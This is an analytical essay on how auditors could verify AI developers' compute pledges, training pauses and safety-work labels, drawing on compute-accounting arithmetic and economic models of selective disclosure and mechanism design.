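Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, and achieves 40 percent utilization. There are about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so the annual total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations

The cluster performs about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. A training run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold, would occupy all of it for 29 days, so nobody could hide one in reasonably accurate records of the cluster's use.

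But if the accounting is accurate only to within 2 percent, up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations could go unexplained. A company could hide a run of that size, which is two and a half times the European Union's default threshold for systemic risk. It could do so without stopping its other work, since 2,000 chips running all year would be enough.

In general, if C is the company's total compute over the period and e is the largest fraction that the auditor cannot account for, the smallest run the auditor can rule out is:

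R = e × C

| Largest error in the books | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent | 7.6 × 10^25 | 7.6 × 10^26 |
| 2 percent | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 0.5 percent | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^25 |

An auditor can also start from the run they need to rule out and calculate how accurate the company's compute records must be. The company with 100,000 chips has to account for all but about 8 percent of its compute to rule out a run of 10^26 operations. This margin shrinks as a company grows, falling to 0.8 percent with a million chips.

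Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. That would be useful for checking how a company divides its compute, but if the company has a million chips, 6 percent of its compute could be enough for several runs above California's threshold.

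The formula covers only recorded compute. If the company may also have a secret cluster, the auditor must add the maximum number of operations that cluster could have performed. A hidden run might also use its chips more efficiently than the average job. In the example, if it reached 60 percent utilization instead of 40, the same 2 percent of chip-hours would yield 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The number format matters too, because chips can do arithmetic faster if they store each number with fewer bits. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates developers' compute from public information, writes in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, that 8-bit arithmetic is usually about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic but 4.4 times as fast on Nvidia's Rubin chips. If the auditor assumed 16-bit arithmetic and the hidden run used 8-bit arithmetic on Rubin chips, a gap estimated at 2.5 × 10^25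 operations could actually be 1.1 × 10^26. A cautious auditor would therefore measure the gap in chip-hours and convert it to operations at the fastest speed a training run could plausibly reach.

More frequent accounts help if the run has to be finished quickly. In the example, a 2 percent error over one month is only 2.1 × 10^24 operations, but a patient company could use that much every month and reach 2.5 × 10^25 by the end of the year. Random errors would partly cancel over 12 months, typically leaving an error of about 0.6 percent of the total. If the logs fall short of capacity by a similar amount every month, the auditor should find out why, though the cause may be innocent, such as routine underreporting of repairs.

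### Which jobs count as safety work?

A company can account for all of its computing power and still mislabel what its chips were doing. This matters for pledges to devote a share of computing power to a particular purpose, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent, whose wording allowed several ways of counting.

In Dean and Larsen's example, research that does not improve capabilities takes 4 percent of compute, and the classifiers that check customers' requests for misuse take another 4 percent. The company could therefore report a safety share of either 4 or 8 percent without falsifying anything. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new internal monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors. At that rate, if a company used half its compute for monitored activity, monitoring would use about 10 percent of the total. The company could count that as safety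 work and meet half of a 20 percent pledge without doing any safety research.

Some jobs serve both purposes. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably may make it safer and easier to sell. Suppose 10 percent of a company's compute goes to work that only improves safety and 15 percent to work of this mixed kind. The safety share is 25 percent if the mixed jobs count in full, 17.5 percent if they count for half, and 10 percent if they don't count. The company would meet a 20 percent pledge only under the first method, so it has to choose the method when it makes the pledge.

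Dean and Larsen would classify a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count too much work as capabilities than too little. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way and that companies cannot escape by redescribing their projects. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but it would give the company no credit for moving compute to safety research. They also suggest ignoring activities that use very little compute.

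This strict rule suits both a limit on capabilities research and a minimum for safety research, because in each case it resolves doubt against the company. But a company might avoid useful safety experiments that have a small commercial benefit, because they would count against its limit.

A job's purpose can also change after it finishes. A customer's conversation with a model is ordinary service, but if the company later trains on it, the compute that produced it has also contributed to a new model. Dean and Larsen put 2 percent of compute in this category, which raises the capabilities share in their example from 64 to 66 percent. The auditor must therefore be able to trace what happened to a job's output.

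Researchers know what a job is for, but they have reason to choose the label that helps their team. Dean and Larsen propose that a mix of AI and people inside the company classify the jobs, and that a third-party auditor verify the classifications. The auditor could sample jobs and compare each description with the code and data. Suppose a job is labeled as safety research and described as "testing whether the model resists manipulation". If the code saves the model's best answers and another job uses them to train the next coding model, the auditor should reject the safety label.

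Dean and Larsen want each disclosure to describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to appear. An auditor could examine a similar sample of the compute that a company labels as safety work. If all 30 labels were correct, the auditor could be 95 percent confident that less than 9.5 percent of that compute was mislabeled. If the company reported a safety share of 20 percent, the true share might then be as low as 18.1 percent. If the auditor sampled 59 labels and all were correct, that lower limit would rise to 19 percent.

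To check a limit on capabilities research, the auditor should sample everything the company does not count as such research, including customer service and idle time.

Companies have begun to publish this kind of figure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also said it would let embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures. If those evaluators can inspect individual jobs as well as the totals, they could test Anthropic's labels in this way.

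### Checking a pause

A pause is easier to verify than a permanent limit because the auditor can focus on a short period, but the auditor needs to know exactly what the company stopped.

The two-week pause that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 covered reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment". In the same statement, OpenAI said that immediately after the Hugging Face incident it had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet. It then decided case by case which jobs could resume. OpenAI announced the two-week pause only afterward and did not give its start and end dates.

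To confirm the two-week pause, an auditor would need:

- the dates, and a list drawn up beforehand of the models intended for deployment, so that the company could not reclassify one as a research model;
- the logs of all reinforcement learning jobs from before, during and after the pause;
- the times at which the company saved copies of each model's weights, which should show a two-week gap in training;
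- an account of what the chips did instead.

The last item matters because the data center may have stayed busy. Reinforcement learning involves running a model many times and rewarding its better attempts, so from outside it can look like ordinary use or testing. Electricity readings would probably not show whether OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning.

Accounts covering only the period of a promised pause would be much more informative than annual ones. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips normally uses 20,000 of them for the training it has promised to pause. In two weeks, those 20,000 chips would perform 9.7 × 10^24 operations. That is less than 1 percent of the company's annual total, so the company could break its promise undetected if its annual accounts balanced only to within 2 percent. But it is 20 percent of the total for those two weeks, so if the two-week accounts balanced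 to within 2 percent, at most a tenth of the usual training could have continued unnoticed.

Anthropic reported its own pause soon afterward. It stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

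In November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. One commenter asked how anyone could know that the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

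An auditor could use the job logs to show that no pretraining took place, but not that Anthropic had ever intended to start in November. For that, the auditor would need evidence from before the decision, such as a dated training schedule, a reservation of chips for November or messages from staff preparing the data. The auditor would also need a definition of when pretraining starts, because developers often do small trial runs before the main one.

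The main run would be hard to conceal. In six weeks, the example cluster could perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic also announced the delay while it was under way. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that embedded evaluators have already begun work at Anthropic. They could check the remaining weeks as they happen if Anthropic lets them see the job logs.

A company can keep a pledge to delay a training run and still use the idle chips for experiments that make the next run more effective. Lifland warns that this could produce a sudden burst of progress when training resumes. If the pledge was to slow development rather than to postpone one run, the auditor has to check the company's research compute as well.

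### When frontier models need less compute

Public estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models had typically been too high, according to the company's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, dated 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to backslashN.

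In an earlier case, in March 2025, a writer published a correction reporting that Anthropic had contacted him to say Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not be considered a 10^26 model (Willison, 2025).

Nesov had guessed that the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s. After Kaplan's statement, he revised his estimates and now thinks it may have taken half as many chips. His calculation depended on guesses about the number format, the utilization, the size of the model and the amount of training text. Such estimates are useful for following broad trends, but with errors this large, they can't be used to decide whether a particular run crossed a legal threshold. Kaplan's figure is presumably much more accurate because Anthropic has the logs, but an auditor would still have to read them to confirm it.

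SB 53 could still cover Anthropic despite the statement, because a developer needs only one model above 10^26 operations to be covered, and "most" allows exceptions. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than that. Models below California's threshold may also exceed the European one.

If some frontier models are trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a threshold at that level is a poor filter, which weakens the case for using training compute to identify dangerous models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already called compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. It recommended using thresholds as an initial filter to decide which models deserve scrutiny, but not as the sole basis for deciding what safeguards they need. Companies can also improve a model's performance by using more compute each time it answers, which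 the *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* identifies as another potential problem for rules based on training compute.

Smaller training runs require auditors to account for compute more accurately. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to a third while a company's total compute doubles, the share that can go unaccounted for falls to a sixth of what it was, from 8 percent to 1.3 percent in the example. backslashN considers this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods could reach the same level with 10^26, which is still a large run.

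Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, describes a choice between two technical checks. The first confirms that monitored chips run only permitted models, which would support a complete halt to training. The second confirms that training stays within a limit, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui considers the second more technically demanding, but it would let some training continue. It becomes harder still as the compute needed for training falls, because regulators would have to keep lowering the limit.

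OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures in response, but warned that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. For example, a company could use reinforcement learning to make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

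An auditor with access to a model could measure its loss on a fixed set of texts without reconstructing months of chip records. But to confirm that no model had crossed the limit, the auditor would have to test all of the company's models, and would still need the compute accounts to look for any unlisted ones.

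## What can truthful but selective disclosure prove?

Compute accounts can expose a gap in a company's records, but few outsiders see those accounts. Customers, journalists and most regulators see only what the company publishes. Even if every published result is true, the overall picture can be wrong because the company can withhold bad results.

Economists have studied this problem since about 1980, mostly with sellers, lawyers and company managers in mind. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) surveys the theory. The theory was not written about AI developers, so the applications to them here are illustrations with invented numbers.

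### What a message proves

*Hard evidence* is evidence that someone can withhold but could not present unless the fact it proves were true. The party that holds it has a *type*, written t, which covers everything it privately knows about itself, including what evidence it has. M(t) is the set of messages that type t can send. A message m proves only that the sender is one of the types able to send it:

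m proves that t belongs to the set of types with m ∈ M(t)

Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a deed to a house. Showing a deed with your name on it proves that you have owned a house or that you have acquired a forged document. The theory of hard evidence mostly assumes that nobody can forge evidence.

Their other example is a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. Someone who can play can prove it by playing a sonata, but someone who can't play has no way to prove that, because a pianist could also just bang on the keys.

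Many pledges have the same structure. Suppose a developer promises that a safety committee will approve each model before release. If the committee approved a model, the developer can show the dated approval. If it didn't, the developer has no approval to show, but a compliant developer could also decline to show one. A missing approval therefore doesn't prove a breach, and the developer may never disclose anything that does.

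A developer that has promised not to do any large training run can show logs of small runs whether or not it has kept the promise. These logs therefore can't distinguish a compliant developer from a non-compliant one unless the compliant developer can prove that its logs are complete.

### When there is time for only one record

Much of the theory assumes that a sender can present all its evidence at once, a condition economists call *full reports* or *normality*. Formally, each type t must have a message m* in M(t), the set of messages it can send, such that any type able to send m* can also send everything else in M(t). Sending m* then proves as much as sending all of t's messages together. A company that can hand over its whole file meets the condition, because the file serves as m*.

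Limited time can prevent someone from proving everything they could otherwise prove. Ben-Porath and colleagues extend the piano example to four people: one can't play, one plays only classical music, one plays only blues, and one plays both. If there is time for only one piece, the person who plays both can't prove it, because a piece in either style could also have come from someone who plays only that style.

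The same difficulty arises when an auditor has only one afternoon, which is enough time to review one set of records. A developer that kept its pledges on testing and on staff access can show records for only one of them, so it looks no better than a developer that kept only that pledge.

Readers can recover some of the lost information from the order in which a developer shows its evidence. In a 1990 model by Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty, a seller has time to prove only one attribute of a product. Suppose a developer has made ten pledges and readers think it had an even chance of keeping each one, so they expect it to have kept five. If the developer chooses which kept pledge to show, readers learn only that it kept at least one, and their estimate barely changes.

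Now suppose everyone expects the developer to show the first pledge on its published list that it kept. If it shows pledge 1, readers raise their estimate of the number of pledges kept to 5.5. If it shows pledge 4, they infer that it broke the first three and lower their estimate to 4. The developer has no reason to skip ahead, since showing a pledge further down the list makes it look worse. An auditor with little time could therefore set the order before asking for evidence.

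A well-informed opponent can help even more. Ben-Porath and colleagues describe a court case in which the defendant has harmed the plaintiff and only the defendant's lawyer has evidence. Each piece can disprove one wrong figure for the damages, and the lawyer may show only one piece. The plaintiff's lawyer, who knows the true figure, speaks first. If the judge accepts the figure the plaintiff's lawyer gives unless the evidence disproves it, the plaintiff's lawyer does best by telling the truth, since the defendant's lawyer would disprove any exaggeration.

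A former employee who knew the size of a secret training run could act as the developer's opponent by revealing it. Groups such as the Midas Project usually can't, because they work from public documents and don't know the true figure.

### Why silence can give a company away

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that a party able to prove the truth may reveal it without being forced to. The result became known as *unraveling*.

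Suppose four developers followed their release policies for 90, 70, 50 and 30 percent of their models, respectively. Readers know the four figures but can't tell which developer has which. Each developer can prove its own figure at no cost or stay silent. Readers rate each developer at the figure they expect it to have, and every developer wants the highest possible rating.

1. The 90 percent developer can get a rating of 90 by proving its figure. If it stays silent along with any other developer, readers will rate it at the group's average, which is below 90. It therefore discloses.
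2. Readers now know that a silent developer has a figure of 70 or less. The 70 percent developer would get less than 70 by staying silent with either of the others, so it discloses too.
3. That leaves 50 and 30. If both stay silent, readers rate them at 40, so the 50 percent developer discloses.
4. Only the 30 percent developer has no reason to disclose, but readers can work out its figure from its silence.

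Developers could also prove something vaguer, such as "at least 50 percent". Milgrom's answer was for readers to hold *skeptical beliefs*, assuming that the sender is the worst type able to send the message. They would treat "at least 50 percent" as exactly 50 percent. A developer then does best by ruling out every figure worse than its own, and readers again learn the truth.

The argument depends on strong assumptions. Readers must respond to every small improvement in the evidence, and every developer must want to look as good as possible. Readers must also know that the evidence exists and that the developer would lose nothing by showing it.

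### Decisions with only a few possible outcomes

Suppose a government agency is deciding which of the four developers to buy from, and wants only those that followed their policies for more than 55 percent of their models. The average is 60 percent, so if none of the developers discloses its figure, the agency buys from all four. The best developer could prove that its figure is 90 percent, but it would gain nothing because the agency is already buying from it. The agency therefore buys from two developers it would have rejected if it had known their figures.

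In another equilibrium, the agency assumes the worst of silent developers, so the two best developers prove their figures and win contracts, and the other two don't. The theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium will occur. An agency with *commitment power*, the ability to bind itself in advance, could secure the better outcome by committing to refuse silent bidders.

Raising the standard to 65 percent helps only if the agency also rejects vague evidence. The average of all four developers is below 65, so they can no longer sell to the agency by disclosing nothing. But the three best could each prove "at least 50 percent". Those three average 70, so an agency that judges them by their average would buy from all three.

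In *Withholding Verifiable Information*, Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026) study how much a seller can gain from truthful but selective disclosure. In one of their examples, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the buyer wants the seller's most profitable offer only if its expected quality is at least 0.75. Any seller whose quality is above 0.5 can prove that it is above 0.5 and reveal nothing more. The average quality of these sellers is 0.75, so the buyer accepts, even though half of them are below 0.75.

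With three possible decisions, some poor products can get a better decision than middling ones. When the seller earns half as much from the middle decision as from the best one, its most profitable equilibrium gives the best decision to products with quality above 0.6875 and to some poor ones, with quality between 0.25 and 0.3125. Products of middling quality get only the middle decision. The poor products get the best decision because they are grouped with very good ones, which raise the group's average quality enough.

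Shishkin and colleagues find that full disclosure is still an equilibrium in these games, but the seller may prefer another equilibrium. This is a reason for auditors to report a compliance rate instead of a pass or fail. If customers then pay more for each extra point of compliance, a developer far above the minimum has a reason to prove its rate.

A sender who gains nothing by being fully known has no reason to disclose everything, even if the receiver can respond flexibly. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024), in *From Design to Disclosure*, give the example of a buyer who could prove to a monopolist how much she values a product. The monopolist would then charge her exactly that amount, so she has no reason to prove it. Similarly, a developer won't volunteer evidence of how long a delay it could tolerate if its regulator would respond by requiring a delay of that length.

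### When the record may not exist

Unraveling also fails if a company might be silent because it has no evidence. In Ronald Dye's 1985 model, the sender may or may not have proof of its quality, and it can't prove that it has none. Economists call this *Dye evidence*.

Let v be the developer's quality and v* the value that readers put on silence. A developer with a record discloses it if v is above v* and hides it if v is below. Silent developers therefore include everyone without a record and everyone with a bad one, and readers have to value silence at the average of that group:

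v* = the average of v among developers that have no record or have v ≤ v*

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a developer has a record it can show with probability q, whatever its quality. A share 1 − q of developers have no record, and their average quality is 1/2. A share qv* have a record and hide it, and their average quality is v*/2. So

v* = [(1 − q)/2 + q(v*)²/2] / [(1 − q) + qv*]

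Multiplying out gives q(v*)² + 2(1 − q)v* − (1 − q) = 0. If s is the square root of 1 − q, the solution is

v* = s / (1 + s)

The share of developers that stay silent is s, and the share of silent developers that are hiding a record is 1 − s.

| Chance that a record exists (q) | Value of silence (v*) | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
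| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When only half of developers have records, most silent developers have none, so readers can't assume that a silent developer is hiding something. A developer with a quality of 0.4 can then safely withhold its records. When 99 percent have records, nine out of ten silent developers are withholding them, and the same developer would do much better to disclose.

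A duty to keep records affects what readers can infer even when they never see the records. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep test records or chip logs, so a developer asked for them can plausibly answer that it didn't keep them. If the law required it to keep them, that answer would be either an admission of a violation or hard to believe.

Such a duty is harsh on an honest developer that loses its records. *Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023) gives an example with types numbered from 1 to 1,000, in which every type can prove its number except type 1,000, the best. Type 1,000 is twice as likely as each of the others. Types 1 to 61 stay silent to be mistaken for it, so the expected value of a silent type is only 61.76. A developer with an excellent compliance history but no logs could be in the same position, which gives it a strong reason to keep logs.

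The formula assumes that good and bad developers are equally likely to have records. Careless developers probably lose more of them, in which case silence is a worse sign than the table suggests.

### Delay and gambling

A company's silence becomes more suspicious the longer it lasts. In Hyun Song Shin's 2003 model, which Ben-Porath and colleagues summarize, a manager may receive proof of a project's success or failure at any of several dates and discloses only successes.

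Suppose readers think a model has an 80 percent chance of passing a safety evaluation, and that each month there is a 50 percent chance that the developer gets the result. A reader who expects the developer to publish a pass and withhold a failure should lower the estimate to 67 percent after one silent month and to 33 percent after three. A pass published in the fourth month therefore changes readers' estimates much more than one published in the first. If developers had to publish every result as it arrived, readers could learn nothing from a delay about whether the model had passed.

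Selective disclosure can also lead a company to make worse decisions. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues' survey, a manager who cares only about the current share price chooses between a project worth 4 for certain and one equally likely to be worth 6 or 0. If investors expect the safe project, they price the company at 4 when the manager discloses nothing. The manager can secretly choose the gamble, disclose a 6 when there is proof of it, and hide a 0. If the manager has a 50 percent chance of having proof of the outcome, the expected share price is 4.5, although the gamble is worth only 3 on average.

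Investors will eventually anticipate this and lower the price, but the manager can't gain by returning to the safe project if investors value silence at its full worth. In these models, the firm's value can fall to almost half of what the best project would bring. An AI developer that publishes only its successes has a similar reason to prefer an erratic safety method to a reliable one with better average results.

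### When showing the record is costly

Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model gives every company a record but makes disclosure expensive. For an AI developer, the cost might be a trade secret that helps a competitor or a detail that helps an attacker. If disclosure costs c, a developer discloses only if its quality is at least v* + c. With quality again spread evenly from 0 to 1, the silent developers have an average quality of (v* + c)/2. Setting this equal to v* gives

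v* = c

Developers with quality below 2c stay silent. A cost of 0.1 silences the bottom fifth, and a cost of 0.5 silences everyone.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) combines Verrecchia's model with Dye's. Each company has a disclosure cost that readers can't observe. If the cost is the same for every company, the result is Verrecchia's model. If it is zero for some companies and infinite for the rest, the result is Dye's, because a company with no record to disclose is equivalent to one with an infinite disclosure cost.

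They also show that full disclosure is possible even when disclosing has a cost, contrary to a common belief. In their model, where values start at zero, a full-disclosure equilibrium exists as long as disclosing never costs a developer more than its information is worth. For example, if disclosure costs each developer a tenth of its own quality, the bottom group no longer has a reason to stay silent, and everyone discloses. How costs vary between developers can matter as much as the average cost.

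Bertomeu and colleagues fitted the model to companies' earnings forecasts and found evidence of high disclosure costs that vary widely between companies. Many companies also published bad news, which the standard models rule out. A company might do so because it fears being sued for staying silent. An unflattering result in an AI developer's safety report is therefore weak evidence that the developer has published all such results.

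Readers can't observe how much disclosure would harm a developer, so they can't tell whether it is withholding a record to protect a real secret or to avoid embarrassment. A confidential audit reduces this problem by making disclosure less risky for the developer. A developer that refuses to show a test record even to an auditor on its own premises can no longer blame the risk of publication.

### Publishing the good results and redacting the rest

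Suppose a careful developer's models pass 90 percent of safety evaluations and a careless developer's pass 50 percent. A developer publishes five evaluations, all of which its model passed. If it ran only those five, the results are strong evidence that it is careful, because a careful developer's model would pass all five 59 percent of the time and a careless developer's only 3 percent.

How much published results prove depends on how many others the developer could have published. If a developer ran 20 evaluations and chose five passes to publish, those passes are almost worthless as evidence, even though every published result is true. A careless developer would have at least five passes to choose from 99.4 percent of the time.

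Readers often don't know that number. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a sender who runs one public test and may then run others in private, which the receiver sees only if the sender discloses them. A developer that announces one evaluation in advance and adds others later is in much the same position. The announced evaluation is better evidence because the developer could not drop it after seeing the result.

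A company can also choose where its record begins. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) models a hedge fund that shows investors its recent returns but can secretly cut off earlier ones. Investors don't know when trading started, so however long the record is, they have to allow for earlier losses. The fund sometimes leaves in a few early losses, and investors think no better or worse of it. Similarly, if a developer publishes six months of monitoring data that starts with some failures, those failures don't prove that the data are complete. Readers need a start date that the developer didn't choose after seeing the data.

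A visible redaction is more informative than an omission because readers know that something was hidden, though they can't be sure why. Dye's model fits this case if q is the chance that the developer could safely have published the passage. Suppose readers put q at 90 percent, and a passage is equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1 on how favorable it is to the developer. Readers should then value a redacted passage at 0.24, well below the average of 0.5.

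A trusted reviewer can distinguish redactions made for safety from those made only to avoid embarrassment, as METR did for Anthropic's reports. Once a reviewer confirms that a passage was unsafe to publish, readers have no reason to value it below 0.5. A developer that hid a passage only because it was embarrassing can no longer credibly claim that it did so for safety.

### Are readers suspicious enough?

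Unraveling depends on readers treating silence as bad news. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Without repeated feedback, many receivers weren't skeptical enough about withheld information. Readers of AI safety reports get very little feedback because they seldom learn what a withheld evaluation found.

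In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment closer to choosing which evaluations to publish. A computer picked a red or a yellow urn with equal probability and drew balls marked A, B, C or D from it. In the red urn, 45 percent of the balls were As and 10 percent were Ds, and in the yellow urn these shares were reversed. The sender saw the urn's color and all the drawn balls, then showed the receiver at most one or at most three of them. The receiver then guessed the probability that the urn was red. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones.

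The 414 participants, all students at Columbia and New York University, played 30 rounds each. They knew how many balls the sender had drawn and how many the sender could show. The table gives results from the last 15 rounds for senders who could show three balls. In the average grade, an A counts as 4 and a D as 1, and a ball that the sender could have shown but didn't counts as a D. The last column is the correlation between the urn's color and the best guess a receiver could have made, given how senders behaved.

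| Balls drawn | Share of the three places used | Average grade | Information available to receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 2.27 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 95% | 3.24 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 97% | 3.54 | 0.39 |

When senders had only three balls, they hid many of the bad ones. With 50, they almost always had good ones to show, so they hid very little in this sense, but receivers could learn much less from what they saw. Moderate selection made disclosure more informative. Three balls chosen from ten were more informative than three out of three, partly because a sender who still showed a C or D after ten draws probably had the yellow urn.

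Receivers became more skeptical as the pool grew, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average when the sender had drawn one ball, which is almost exactly right, and at 0.64 when the sender had drawn 50. If every sender had shown the best ball available, the right answer for 50 balls would have been 0.50, since even the yellow urn produces at least one A in 99.5 percent of 50-ball draws. Given how senders actually behaved, receivers made only about two-thirds of the necessary correction for a pool of 50.

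Some senders were more candid than the theory predicts. Among those choosing three balls from 50, about 17 percent showed good balls when the urn was red but often showed bad ones when it was yellow. Farina and colleagues interpret this as an aversion to deceiving people. These senders averaged 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who selected the best balls regardless of the urn's color. A company has much more at stake than a student in a laboratory, so it would be unwise to count on the same candor from one.

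Other experiments give mixed results on how well people adjust. Koch, Penczynski and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Skepticism in the Face of Uncertainty*, found that buyers adapted quite effectively when they were unsure how much verifiable information was available, and if anything became more skeptical. This is encouraging, because readers of safety reports usually face the same uncertainty. But in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, when a sender disclosed one attribute and omitted another, receivers did not become more skeptical about the omitted one. A developer that publishes its cybersecurity results and omits its biological ones might benefit from the same mistake.

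A good reputation can also make it easier to withhold information. *When Public Signals Backfire* reports an experiment in which receivers also saw a public signal related to the sender's private information. When the signal was more favorable, senders disclosed less and receivers interpreted silence more generously. Receivers could end up less informed than if there had been no signal. For an AI developer, the signal might be a strong score on a public safety benchmark, which could make readers more forgiving if the developer doesn't publish its internal results.

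Farina and colleagues' results suggest that requiring developers to publish a fixed number of evaluations would achieve little. Senders with 50 balls already used 97 percent of their places, so forcing them to use the rest would hardly have changed what receivers saw. A list of every evaluation the developer ran, including those whose results it withheld, would be more useful because readers could see how many the developer had chosen from. Readers would still need assurance that the list was complete, and Farina and colleagues warn that policies meant to discourage selection can have unintended consequences. For example, a developer that had to list every evaluation might run fewer.

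## What does an auditor gain by fixing rules and penalties in advance?

In these disclosure models, readers respond to a company's evidence after they see it. An auditor can instead announce beforehand which records they will ask for and the penalty for not producing them. *Mechanism design* is the branch of economics that studies how to choose such rules. Whoever sets the rules lacks the other party's private information, so they try to make honesty that party's most profitable reply.

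In the models, the auditor usually also imposes the penalty. With AI developers, these roles are often separate. An auditor may find a breach, but a regulator, a customer or the company's board has to penalize the developer for it.

### Which lies a rule has to prevent

Economists narrow the search for good rules with the *revelation principle*. In its ordinary form, the principle is that if a complicated procedure produces some result, a simple one can too. In the simple procedure, whoever sets the rules asks the informed party for its type and sets the consequences so that it does best by answering honestly.

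When agents hold evidence, a designer may have to ask for it as well as for a report. *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence* (Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, 2023) describes two types of agent who want the same prize, only one of which holds a certain document. Asking them which type they are doesn't work, because both will give the winning answer. The designer can separate them by giving the prize to whoever shows the document.

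Green and Laffont (1986) pioneered this work with a model in which a party's type limits which types it can claim to be. Bull and Watson (2007) allowed for any kind of evidence, and Deneckere and Severinov (2008) modeled each separate piece. The principle is simplest when a company can hand over its whole file at once. As before, M(t) is the set of messages type t can send, and m*(t) is its whole file. Let f(t) be the outcome that the rules give to type t, and u(a, t) the value that type t puts on outcome a. Ben-Porath and colleagues explain that a designer can achieve f if and only if two conditions hold:

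- *Imitation:* u(f(t), t) ≥ u(f(t′), t) whenever type t can also show the whole file of type t′, that is, whenever m*(t′) ∈ M(t).
- *Withholding:* for every message m that is not some type's whole file, there is an outcome q with u(f(t), t) ≥ u(q, t) for every type t that can send m.

The designer has to stop a company from imitating another only if it could also show that other company's best evidence. The designer must also respond to missing evidence harshly enough to make withholding it unprofitable.

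An auditor can safely clear every developer that shows a dated committee approval, because one that skipped the committee has none to show. Logs of small training runs are not enough, because a developer that also did a forbidden large run can show them too. Under the imitation condition, the auditor must then treat the violator at least as well as the compliant developer. The auditor can't separate them with rewards or fines based on those logs, so it needs either better evidence, such as compute accounts, or the power to search for the unreported run.

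If an auditor excuses developers who never kept logs, it must also excuse those who are hiding their logs, because any developer can present an empty file. If the law required developers to keep logs, they could no longer excuse an empty file by saying they never kept any.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz point out that withholding is easy to punish if one outcome is worst for every type, as is usually true when money can change hands. An auditor that cannot impose fines can refuse a favorable opinion. But under the White House accord the findings go to the company's own board committee, and a refusal that nobody else learns about may do the company little harm.

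### Asking for one record at random

A developer that kept its pledges on both testing and staff access can't prove it if the auditor has time to review only one set of records. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) were the first to observe that the auditor can solve this by choosing at random which set to review, after the developer has claimed to have kept both pledges.

In Ben-Porath and colleagues' example, a party gets $1 for claiming to have two pieces of evidence and producing the one requested, and pays a $10 fine if it can't. A party with both pieces always gets the dollar. One with a single piece has an even chance of either outcome, so a false claim is worth

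½ × $1 − ½ × $10 = −$4.50

A party that has only one piece does better to admit it. An honest party can therefore in effect prove that it has both pieces by claiming to have them and showing only one.

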